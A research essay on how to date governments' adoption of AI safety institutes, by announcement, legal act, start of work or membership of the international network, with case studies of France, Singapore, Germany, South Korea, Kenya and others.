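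A member state represented only through the EU does not count as having adopted an institute. The Commission stated that the AI Office does not affect the powers of national authorities, and the office does not give the Italian government its own testers. Giving member states the EU's adoption date would also distort the data. If only states count, eight of the ten governments are still at risk in January 2024. France, Germany and Italy would then all adopt on 24 January, and a single EU decision would produce a hazard of 3/8, or 38 per cent. In a study of every country in the world, it would produce 27 tied adoptions.

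The EU's office may still affect what member states do. It might make an institute unnecessary for a small member state, much as a state law could make a city's smoking ban redundant in Shipan and Volden's study. The EU can also have the opposite effect. The missions of France's institute include helping regulators apply the AI Act, so EU law gave France a reason to organise its testers.

For a study of national decisions, it is best to count only states and add a variable for whether a country belonged to the EU once the AI Office existed. A study of the network has to include the EU, which has its own seat.

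### France's two starting points

France has two candidates for its first AI safety institute. The earlier is the AI Evaluation Center, a project of the national computer science institute (Inria) and the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE). The Centre for Future Generations dates it to 1 July 2024.

Clara Chappaz, the French minister responsible for AI, inaugurated the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French name) on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025). INESIA brings together Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it together.

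A rule based on names works poorly for INESIA because the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so the English title depends on the translator.

Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality and that "no new entity is created". Its four partners had already been working on the subject for more than a year when France set it up. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) likewise describes INESIA's mission as bringing together existing organisations.

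A loose rule based on function would push France's adoption date back much further. By 2025, LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language-processing, image-processing and robotics systems. France might therefore count as having adopted an institute around 2010, before the kind of advanced AI that concerns safety institutes existed. A rule based on function has to specify which models count as well as what the testers do.

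France's membership in the network also makes its adoption hard to date. LNE presents the founding of INESIA as the moment when France joined, but France was already one of the ten initial members in November 2024. That was more than two months before it had INESIA, which Le Voyer called its contribution to the network. A coder can count the Evaluation Center as France's institute for that period, but INESIA is then a reorganisation in a country that had already adopted an institute, not an adoption. A coder who dates adoption from INESIA's launch has to accept that France joined the network before it had an institute.

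The 2025 date is better for a study of national institutes, because INESIA has a national mandate and the central government steers it. The Evaluation Center was a narrower project of two public research bodies. Its start date is better for a study of when French bodies organised themselves to test AI, although the two research bodies may have begun cooperating before the centre existed.

INESIA presented its work later still, at a scientific day on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its inauguration. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, researchers had studied whether AI models can contribute to cyberattacks, what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry they share, and how they respond to contested narratives in public debate. They had also worked on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Boursorama's *La France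 avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described what the institute published that day as its first publications.

These topics are closer to the British institute's than the early plans suggested. In 2025 Le Voyer said that INESIA would cover more than security and would deal with all the systems the AI Act regulates, not just the advanced ones. A coder's score for INESIA's focus on advanced AI may depend on the year.

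As with China's association, the result also depends on whether members' work is credited to the central arrangement. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published the technical report on cybersecurity under their own names. Two months earlier, Inria had launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). France has tests of advanced models and published results if members' work counts, but only borrowed staff and little output if it doesn't.

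The better grounds for separating INESIA from the Chinese association are that named parts of the French state steer INESIA and that its members carry out a common programme of tests. Legal personality can't separate the two, because INESIA has none.

### India's hub and spokes

India announced its institute on 30 January 2025, the day before the French inauguration and less than two weeks before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, presented a hub-and-spoke design, with the hub coordinating projects at universities, research institutes and private partners. The institute is part of the safe and trusted AI section of the government's IndiaAI Mission. In consultations the previous October, the ministry had moved the plan away from regulation and towards setting standards and identifying risks.

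Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for an Indian institute seven months before the announcement. They expected it to keep India involved in the international discussions, including the coming summit in France, build national testing capacity, and help Indian firms work across markets. Their essay is evidence that emulation, learning and competition were all plausible motives, but it doesn't show which of these the government acted on.

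India is not on the list of eleven because it joined the wider ministerial statement at Seoul but not the Statement of Intent. It enters the data only if the researcher defines the risk set more broadly, for example as all countries that supported the ministerial statement.

India's announcement shows when the government committed itself, but not that the institute has operated since. To establish that, a coder needs evidence of a staffed hub, partners with agreements and money, and projects those partners carried out for the institute rather than under an older grant. Each of these may have a different date. A coder without such evidence should enter 30 January 2025 as the announcement date and "unknown" as the start of work. Using the January date for both would assume that the institute started work as soon as it was announced, when that step can take many months.

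For hub-and-spoke plans, one reasonable rule is to count the institute as starting work when the hub and at least one partner have begun a joint project on the safety of advanced AI. Waiting for every planned partner would make the start date depend on the slowest one.

### Singapore's centre before and after May 2024

Singapore launched its Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022 mainly to develop "trust technologies", rather than to work on the safety of advanced AI. The government gave it S$50 million for this, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The technologies included ways to analyse data without exposing private information and methods for verifying and explaining how AI systems perform. The centre was also to help companies turn research into products, give them a place to experiment with data sharing, and train 100 researchers.

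If adoption is dated by when the body was created, Singapore comes first, but only because the rule uses the founding date of an older organisation there and the founding dates of new units in Britain and the United States. If the rule also used the older organisation's date for the American institute, it would date US adoption to 1901, when the institute's parent agency, NIST, was founded.

Official descriptions differ on whether the Digital Trust Centre is the Singapore AI Safety Institute or only its host. The institute's *About Us* page describes the centre as "the designated Singapore AISI" and IMDA, the government's digital development agency, as having overall responsibility. The centre's *About Us* page describes it as housing the institute. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes the two as separate parts of a wider system. If the centre is only the host, Singapore has a new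 unit like Britain's, and the 2022 date no longer applies.

If the centre is itself the institute, the case for using the designation date depends on whether the centre's work changed in 2024. Its research agenda did change. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four areas for the new institute: testing and evaluation, safe model design, safeguards for AI-generated content, and governance. Only testing and evaluation has a clear forerunner in the 2022 programme.

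The testing that followed is better evidence than the agenda, because a government can rewrite an agenda without changing what anyone does. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has worked with Japan's institute to translate safety benchmarks, with Canada's to study whether language models judge answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea's to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. The joint test with South Korea must have come after the designation, because South Korea opened its institute only in November 2024.

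There was no such break in funding, which the institute's page still lists as the S$50 million grant that began on 1 October 2022. A coder who required new funding would therefore find no adoption in May 2024, but a coder who required new work could defend either May 2024, when the centre was designated, or the somewhat later date of the first tests.

Singapore had a programme for evaluating language models before the designation, but the centre did not run it. IMDA and the country's data protection commission had developed the testing toolkit AI Verify by 2022. Slides from late 2023 on the site of JTC 1 (2023), an international standards committee for information technology, show that the AI Verify programme was starting to evaluate large language models and compiling a catalogue of existing tests. On 31 May 2024, nine days after the designation, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched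 Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing such models, according to Lee & Lee's *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation finalise Governance Framework for Generative AI*. The institute now describes Moonshot as its own tool.

IMDA has remained involved. TechNode Global reported that in 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft on evaluation methods and access to frontier models, with the institute taking part in the work on access.

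A coder who dates Singapore by function should therefore start with IMDA and AI Verify in late 2023 rather than the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022. Even the later date is generous, because it gives Singapore credit for cataloguing tests, which is less than running them. It places Singapore at about the same time as Britain and the United States instead of well ahead of them.

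## Dating adoption by announcement, legal act or start of work

Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement on 21 May 2024 but did not decide to set up an institute of its own until 8 June 2026. The National Security Council, a group of ministers and security officials led by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, took the decision. According to Pralle and colleagues, a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that a "nucleus" of the institute was already operational. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August but had not yet settled its permanent legal form.

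The nucleus of Germany's institute draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. People were therefore at work before the formal announcement, and a coder who mechanically dates adoption by the start of work will record that Germany started its institute before announcing it.

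| Date | Event | Days since the Seoul Statement | Possible use in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Germany endorses the Seoul Statement | 0 | General support for such institutes, no plan for one |
| 8 June 2026 | The National Security Council decides to set one up | 748 | Announcement, and the nearest thing to a legal act |
| Early August 2026 | The digital ministry confirms that the nucleus is working | About 805 | Latest possible start of work |
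| 31 August 2026 | The government formally announces the institute | 832 | Official launch |
| Undecided | A law or company charter gives it a permanent form | | Legal act, if only a founding instrument counts |

The oddity disappears if "announcement" means the first official public commitment to create a particular body. Under that definition, the June decision was the announcement and the August event was a launch, whatever the government called it.

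The Seoul Statement is too early to count as Germany's announcement because its endorsers backed the creation or expansion of institutes in general. In September 2024, the Centre for Future Generations still left Germany out of its comparison because the government had announced no substantial detail. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) nevertheless described the government's plan as keeping the promise Germany made at Seoul.

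The start of work is harder to date. The ministry's confirmation shows that the nucleus was running by early August, but not when it began. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, instead says the institute started work at the end of the month, with little ceremony. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), from the business promotion site Invest in Berlin, describes the two agencies as already examining leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for loss of control. I would not base an analysis on a difference of three or four weeks, but a coder has to enter a date. Early August is the better choice if a working team is enough, and 31 August if the institute has to exist publicly as an institute.

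### Dates for eight countries

Outside Germany, the gap between announcement and launch ranges from a week to more than seven months.

| Country | Announcement | Launch or start of work | Gap in days | Legal basis at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | 7 | Policy paper |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | 7 February 2024, director named | 98 | Departmental decision |
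| Japan | 21 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | 55 | Executive decision |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 219 | Executive decision, with money in the budget |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 190 | Executive decision, with a statute later |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | Open | Executive decision |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 84 | National Security Council decision |
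| Malaysia | By 24 November 2026 | Still in development | Open | None yet |

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute at a meeting of the government's AI strategy council. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, promised one in a package of AI spending shortly before the 2024 budget. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, promised one at the Seoul summit.

The launch dates mark different kinds of events. Britain, Canada and South Korea held official launches, while the American date is the day the Commerce Department named the institute's first director. If Germany's start is dated to early August instead, its gap falls from 84 days to about eight weeks.

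Britain's seven-day gap is also misleading because the government had announced the taskforce behind the institute on 24 April 2023, 192 days before the launch. Using that date for Britain instead of the October one raises the median gap for the six countries that have both dates from 91 days to 144.

Published datasets also contain plain errors. The Centre for Future Generations dates Japan's institute to 4 February 2024, ten days early, perhaps because someone dropped a digit. Digital Policy Alert's description of the British institute gives 2 November 2023, but the timeline on the same page marks the measure as adopted on 1 January 2023, which looks like a placeholder for a year without a day or month. Anyone who sorts the downloaded timeline by date will place Britain's institute almost four months before even the taskforce.

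### Announcements

An announcement shows a government's intent. It is usually the first event that other governments can see and respond to, so it suits studies of diffusion. To document an announcement, a coder needs a dated official text or recording in which someone entitled to speak for the government commits it to setting up an institute.

Press reports are weaker evidence, partly because they can carry the next day's date. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) appeared at 00:24 on 9 June, the day after the German decision. It also describes the founding in three ways, and a coder working from a search result could enter any of them. According to the headline, the government "gründet" (founds) an institute; according to the first sentence, the council has decided to found it; and according to an AI-generated summary, the government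 plans to found one.

Governments also announce the same institute more than once. Donelan dated the British announcement to 26 October, but Infosecurity Magazine (2023) reported that the Prime Minister announced the institute's creation in his closing speech at Bletchley Park on 2 November. Coders can resolve this by using the first commitment, provided they search for earlier ones equally carefully in every country. A coder who reads only English will easily find Britain's statements but will tend to date Japan's and South Korea's commitments too late, which makes Britain look more like the leader.

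Dating adoption by announcement requires a rule for how definite the announcement must be. Canada's came with C$50 million, and Australia's gave an expected opening in early 2026. But four months after the Seoul summit, the Centre for Future Generations still listed South Korea among the countries without substantial detail, so a coder who requires a host, a budget or an opening date may have to date South Korea's adoption to later in 2024.

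Malaysia has gone further than a bare promise. On 24 November 2026, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute under a body called AI Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He said the institute would research, test and assess AI safety risks and develop evaluation methods and standards. His statement is enough to code an announcement by that date, but not to show that the institute is working. The first public commitment may be older.

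This rule can count countries whose announcements come to nothing. Seven of the eight countries in the table have since launched an institute or, in Australia's case, set a timetable for one. However, the table is biased towards successes, because people compile such tables by starting with countries known for their institutes and working back to the first announcement. A government that announced an institute in 2024 and quietly dropped the idea would be left out. To learn how often announcements fail, researchers would have to collect the announcements first and follow each one forward.

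Even accurate announcement dates can suggest an order of influence that the evidence does not support. The American announcement came six days after the British one, and the U.S. Department of Commerce was already planning to work with "the UK's AI Safety Institute". The next day the UK government said it had agreed a partnership with the American institute. Officials in the two countries had evidently been talking, so the order of the announcements is poor evidence of which government had the idea first or persuaded the other.

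### Legal acts

Dating adoption by legal act measures formal authority. A legal act can set a body's duties, powers and funding in a form that a later government must take deliberate steps to undo. The evidence is the act's text and the dates it was adopted and took effect, which may differ, as they do for the EU AI Office.

Few AI safety institutes have a legal act in this sense, and some documents can be mistaken for one. The British founding document is a command paper, which is a way for ministers to put a document before Parliament, and the UK government labels it a policy paper. Parliament did not have to pass anything for the institute to exist. A coder unfamiliar with British practice might still take the document for legislation, because it bears the words "Presented to Parliament" and "by Command of His Majesty", along with the number CP 960.

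President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, did not create the US institute. A coder could mistake it for the founding act because the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later and said it would support the department's responsibilities under the order. The department was also inconsistent about when the institute came into being. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute "will be established" in one sentence and "was established" two sentences later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name. A 2024 Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would have given the institute a basis in statute, but that Congress ended without passing it.

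South Korea did pass one. Its AI Basic Act has an article on the AI safety institute, and the dates run in the opposite order from the one a coder might expect:

- 27 November 2024: the institute opens
- 26 December 2024: the National Assembly passes the Act
- 21 January 2025: the government promulgates it
- 22 January 2026: the Act takes effect

The institute opened 29 days before the vote and 421 days before the law took effect. Under the article, the science minister "may" operate an institute for AI safety work. The article gives the existing institute a statutory basis but does not oblige the minister to keep one.

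Among the seven countries in the table that have launched or scheduled an institute, only South Korea appears to have a statute that provides for its institute by name. Dating adoption by statute alone would therefore give a poor history of how the idea spread. South Korea would be the first country to adopt, and Britain would still not have done so. If the EU were included, its AI Office would come first, because the AI Act gave it statutory tasks in August 2024.

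A looser rule that accepts any formal decision brings back most of the excluded cases, but it mixes acts of very different weight. For example, Germany's National Security Council made a decision at the top of government that named no legal form, while Canada put money in a budget. The coder ends up comparing governments' administrative procedures. Where a minister can set up a unit inside a department without a published instrument, the legal date and the announcement date will often be the same, because the announcement is the only document.

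Malaysia may add to the confusion because its government is developing an institute while also preparing an AI Governance Bill, which includes a system for reporting AI incidents. The minister described the institute's development as separate from the legislation, so the day the bill passes should not automatically count as the institute's founding date.

Legal form is worth recording because it affects what an institute can do. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the German institute a limited company owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation across financial years and, where there are compelling reasons, decide for itself to pay staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues argue that an institute competing with AI companies for staff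 needs similar freedom. They also worry, as Petropoulos does in the EU's case, that companies may not trust an institute tied to regulators.

SPRIND began operating in 2019 but did not get its special law until 2023. If Germany's AI institute follows the same course, a coder who dates adoption by legal act will have to choose between the June 2026 decision and a statute passed well after the institute started work. The June decision is better for a study of adoption, because the later statute would reorganise an institute Germany already had.

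### Starts of work

The date an institute starts work matters most to anyone who wants to know when a government had the capacity to test an AI system. It is also the hardest of the three dates to determine, because a coder might look for a director, staff, a budget or a first publication, and these can come many months apart.

Possible dates for the start of work at the American institute are months apart. The Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as director on 7 February 2024, 98 days after announcing the institute. Paul Christiano joined as head of AI safety on 16 April, day 167. About a year after the announcement, the department reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute and completed a test of a new advanced model before its release. Each of these is a reasonable sign that work had begun. The American start falls a week before Japan's launch if dated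 by Kelly's appointment, but two months after it if dated by Christiano's arrival.

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

- A director may be the only employee for some time.
- Staff may be on loan, as in Germany, or may have been doing similar work for years. The AI-generated summary in Die Zeit has the BSI already handling these tasks before the June decision.
- A budget may predate the institute, or the government may not publish it. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on a company website, reports that the German announcement gave no budget or number of posts. Bitkom had asked for at least €100 million over the first two years.
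- A first publication comes late, and later still for an institute that works on secrets.

Britain had researchers in place before it launched its AI safety institute on 2 November 2023. At the launch, the government referred to "four months" spent building a team that could evaluate advanced models, which puts the start of work in about early July. The institute's first task was still to set up the processes for testing new models before release, so the July date marks the start of the team's work, not the completion of a testing operation.

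The taskforce's announcement in April is too early to count as adoption under this rule. The taskforce had no chair until June, and its remit was wider than the institute's. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took over the safety research and evaluations, while the ministry kept the work on new uses of AI in the public sector and on strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. A coder who treats the taskforce as the institute under an earlier name would therefore include work that never became part of the institute.

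Britain and Germany both had a team working inside government before they formally launched an institute, which the usual dates don't show. Germany had already decided to create the institute when the nucleus began, whereas the British government set up a taskforce and later decided to make it permanent.

Official launch dates are easy to find, but governments choose them partly for the audience. Britain launched its institute on the last day of the Bletchley summit. Canada and South Korea both launched theirs in November 2024, within about a week of the first meeting of the international network. Monthly data therefore gives the two countries the same adoption date, which may reflect the timing of the meeting more than how quickly either government recruited staff.

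Dating adoption by the start of work creates a more serious problem for diffusion research, because the date depends partly on how long a government takes to carry out its decision. Canada launched its institute 15 days before South Korea did. A statistical model that uses launch dates could therefore count the Canadian launch as a possible influence on South Korea's adoption, even though President Yoon had committed South Korea to an institute six months earlier. The Canadian launch might have affected the timing of the Korean one, but it cannot have caused the decision.

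### When only a range is known

Often the evidence gives only the limits within which work began. Let A be the announcement date and S the unknown start. If S falls after a date L and no later than a date U, the gap must satisfy

L − A < S − A ≤ U − A.

Australia's government announced its institute on 25 November 2025 and expected it to be operational in early 2026, but a planned opening doesn't prove that the institute opened. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, lists Australia among the places that have established one. If that is right, the institute opened no more than 282 days after it was announced. The article is only moderate evidence, because it gives no opening dates and its list also includes Kenya, which joined the network without a clearly documented institute of its own.

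For Germany, L is the June decision and U is the ministry's confirmation in early August. Malaysia has no U because the institute had not started work when the minister spoke. In statistical terms, Germany's start date is *interval-censored* and Malaysia's is *right-censored*. A researcher can use both cases without inventing a date. If F(t) is the probability under the model that work has begun by time t, an interval-censored case contributes F(U) − F(L) to the likelihood, the probability that work began between L and U. A right-censored case contributes 1 − F(L), the probability that work had not begun by the last date observed.

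Entering the midpoint of the range is simpler, but it makes a guess look like an observation. Leaving Malaysia out is worse for a study of how long institutes take to set up, because it removes a slow or unfinished case and makes the typical gap look shorter.

Later sources do not always narrow the range. Wählisch's article appeared three days after the German government had chosen Berlin and announced the launch, yet it describes Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken as still competing to host the institute. A coder who treated its facts as current at publication would conclude that Germany had not launched by 3 September. An updated page, in contrast, can describe events that happened after its original publication date. Pralle and colleagues first published their report on 19 August 2026 and revised it on 16 October, so a report labelled August can include events from 31 August. The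 coder has to record which version supplied the date.

### How quickly the first institutes got going

In a September 2024 Centre for Future Generations brief, Petropoulos used dates like these to argue that the EU AI Office was slow. He reported that Britain's institute published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, and that the American institute hired Christiano after 74 days. The EU office still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

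He counted from the day each body announced its senior leadership, which he considered a conservative choice. For Britain, that was 18 June 2023, when the taskforce's chair was announced. The British report came 81 days later, on 7 September, so it came from the taskforce, seven weeks before the Prime Minister announced the institute. By the time of the report, the taskforce had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories, added the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to its advisory board, and hired David Krueger and Yarin Gal as research leads.

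The EU's starting date is less certain because the brief gives two dates, and the new units began later than either. The brief's American date is 2 February 2024, five days before the Commerce Department named the director. The table shows how the figures change with the starting event. The 104-day count implies that Petropoulos was writing around 5 September.

| What the clock measures | Starting event | Days |
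|---|---|---|
| Britain: time to first progress report | Taskforce announced, 24 April 2023 | 136 |
| | Taskforce chair named, 18 June 2023 | 81 |
| | Institute announced, 26 October 2023 | −49 |
| United States: time to hiring a head of AI safety | Institute announced, 1 November 2023 | 167 |
| | Director named, according to the brief, 2 February 2024 | 74 |
| | Director named, according to the Commerce Department, 7 February 2024 | 69 |
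| EU: time without a head of AI safety | Commission decision, 24 January 2024 | More than 225 |
| | Launch, according to the brief's text, 24 May 2024 | More than 104 |
| | Leaders announced, 29 May 2024 | More than 99 |
| | New units begin, 16 June 2024 | More than 81 |

If the EU office is dated from the start of its safety unit, it had been running for about as long as the British taskforce had when the taskforce published its report. The British figure is negative, which makes no sense as a measure of speed, because the institute is dated by its own announcement but credited with the taskforce's earlier work.

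Petropoulos also tested another starting point. He wrote that counting from when each body was funded and announced would put the EU office a further 40 days behind the American institute and a further 80 behind the British one. The dates in the table give extra delays of 28 and 66 days if the EU's start is 24 January, the date of the Commission's decision. His figures fit an EU start about two weeks earlier, though he may have rounded them.

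The endpoints also differ. They are a progress report, a senior appointment and an unfilled post, and an institute could do well on one and badly on another. The fairest comparison is between the American and EU bodies, since both figures concern a head of AI safety. The EU was slower than the US from every starting point in the table, by at least 7 days on the choice most favourable to it and by at least 58 days when both counts begin with the founding announcement or decision. The criticism of the EU's hiring holds up, but the size of the delay depends heavily on the starting point.

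## Dating adoption by membership of the international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its membership list is attractive to coders who have struggled to date a promise in Seoul or the start of work in Berlin. The list is public, gives every member the same exact date, and seems to settle what counts as an institute, because the members have accepted one another. It has also been stable. UKTN (2025) listed the same ten members when the network changed its name in December 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed them again in July 2026.

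Kenya has belonged to the network from the start, although it still had no institute in September 2026. India announced an institute in January 2025 and was still outside the network almost eighteen months later.

### What governments signed in Seoul

The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, which produced several texts with different signatories. On 21 May, leaders of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The next day, ministers from more than two dozen governments issued a separate statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), whose preamble lists Kenya and India. A report that Kenya "signed at Seoul" can therefore be true even though Kenya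 did not endorse the Statement of Intent.

The Statement of Intent, which the UK government published the same day, praises work on public or state-backed bodies that "facilitate" research on AI safety, tests or the writing of guidance, and it gives AI safety institutes as an example. Under this wording, AI safety institutes are only one kind of qualifying institution, and any one of the three activities is enough. A body that pays others to do the research also fits, because the text says "facilitate". The Declaration is broader still, since its fourth paragraph also covers research programmes and "supervisory bodies" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

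The leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop" a network "among key partners". They set no conditions for joining and did not promise to found institutes. Some accounts go further than the text. For example, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Statement "establishes" the network.

Even the date of entry is inexact. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network's launch at Seoul in May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). That release, from September, named the ten initial members. In November the members wrote that they had gathered "to launch" the network. A coder could defend any of the three months for the Seoul signatories, but only September or November for Kenya, which was not one of them. Using each member's earliest possible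 date would make Kenya appear to have joined later than the others, although all ten members founded the network together.

### Who was invited

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that Germany and Italy were taking part only through the EU after the last place went to Kenya. They found that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and thought it was better understood as a gathering of different bodies than as a single body.

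With no written criteria, admission depended on the founders, and the public record suggests that the United States mainly decided. It named the members, hosted the first meeting and became the first chair. In the September release, Raimondo described the American approach as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". Britain has since gained influence too. It became Network Coordinator when the network was renamed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

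The US government did not explain why it chose Kenya. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, credits deliberate diplomatic positioning, which began when President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. Thigo represented Kenya, the only African member, in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The founders had their own reason to want an African government. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised in its mission statement to engage countries "at all levels of development", which would have been less convincing from a group of rich countries. Kenya could have been chosen for either reason without having anyone testing AI models.

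Italy's absence is just as poor a guide to Italian policy. Italy endorsed the Seoul Statement and had no known institute, but the same was true of Australia, which got a seat. A plain "no" for Italy would also hide its representation through the EU's office. Three codes work better: own seat, represented through the EU, and not represented. France would be coded as having its own seat, although the EU also represents it.

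### Members without an institute

Six of the ten members already had a recognisable body when they met: Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU. The table shows the other four members and three governments that are not members in their own right.

| Country | Endorsed the Seoul Statement | Place in the network | National institute on 21 November 2024 | National institute in late 2026 |
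|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Member | None announced | Announced in November 2025 |
| France | Yes | Member | None, but two public bodies ran an evaluation project | INESIA, since January 2025 |
| South Korea | Yes | Member | Promised, and opened six days later | Open |
| Kenya | No | Member | None | Proposed in a draft policy |
| Germany | Yes | Through the EU | None | Launched in August 2026 |
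| Italy | Yes | Through the EU | None | None known |
| India | No | None | None | Announced in January 2025 |

The error is trivial for South Korea but 369 days for Australia, the time from the San Francisco meeting to the announcement of an institute. A coder might reply that the US government had invited either an institute or an "equivalent" scientific office, and that Australia had such an office. There is some evidence for this. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet on the first meeting, reports that Australia was putting A$2.2 million a year into research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, through its national science agency, CSIRO. Publicly funded research of this kind fits the loose Seoul wording but is not the same as testing advanced models. If CSIRO does count as Australia's institute,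 the adoption date should be the day it took up this work, not the date of the San Francisco meeting.

Kenya's case takes more checking, because officials and journalists have written about a Kenyan institute in increasingly definite terms. In the national AI strategy of March 2025, four months after Kenya joined the network, the government said only that it would "potentially develop" a national AI risk and safety institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

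A draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies set out a firmer plan in July 2026. The ministry responsible for the digital economy took comments on it from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*. Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* that a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created" to check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide deployment. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds that the institute would test and benchmark models, probe them for weaknesses and track incidents.

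The draft appeared twenty months after Kenya joined the network. It was still a draft on 10 September, when *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reported an official's account of its progress. A week later, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) made no mention of an institute and described Kenya as working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety, with a particular focus on children.

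Kenya has set up other bodies that a coder might enter by mistake. The cabinet created a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026. Its job is to steer strategy and coordinate ministries, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, so it is a committee of politicians, not a technical body. Thigo also established an AI centre of excellence at JKUAT, a public university, in December 2025. The university calls it Kenya's national AI hub, but the centre exists to build skills and capacity. In July 2026 it became a founding member of a different global AI network, which is supported by the UN.

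Kenya's entry should therefore show membership from November 2024, a proposal from July 2026 and no start of work. The proposal is weaker evidence than Malaysia's announcement because the Kenyan ministry was still consulting the public. If the cabinet approves the policy with the institute in it, the date of approval would be a reasonable announcement date.

### Institutes outside the network

Relying on membership can also miss countries that have adopted the model, and India is the clearest case. Its government announced an institute ten weeks after the San Francisco meeting, but India was not among the members the British institute listed on 23 July 2026.

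Germany is a harder case because the July list came out six weeks after the country decided to found an institute, but before the formal launch at the end of August. Germany's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about whether the network would admit the new institute. No later change of membership is known, so the last clear evidence still shows the original ten members.

China has never been a member of the network, for reasons that have little to do with its institutions, so a Chinese body could meet every technical condition and still not be admitted. Adan and colleagues thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government despite China's importance in AI development. They suggested admitting specific Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers.

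### How an intention became ten institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (17 November 2026) that governments had set up organisations like Britain's institute "in 10 other countries, including France and Japan". For this claim, they link to a UK government press release of 21 May 2024, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

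The press release doesn't support the claim. According to it, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network. Britain is one of the ten, so the "others" are nine countries and the EU. The release lists only three that had launched institutes after Britain: the United States, Japan and Singapore. France, which the article gives as an example, founded its national institute eight months after the press release.

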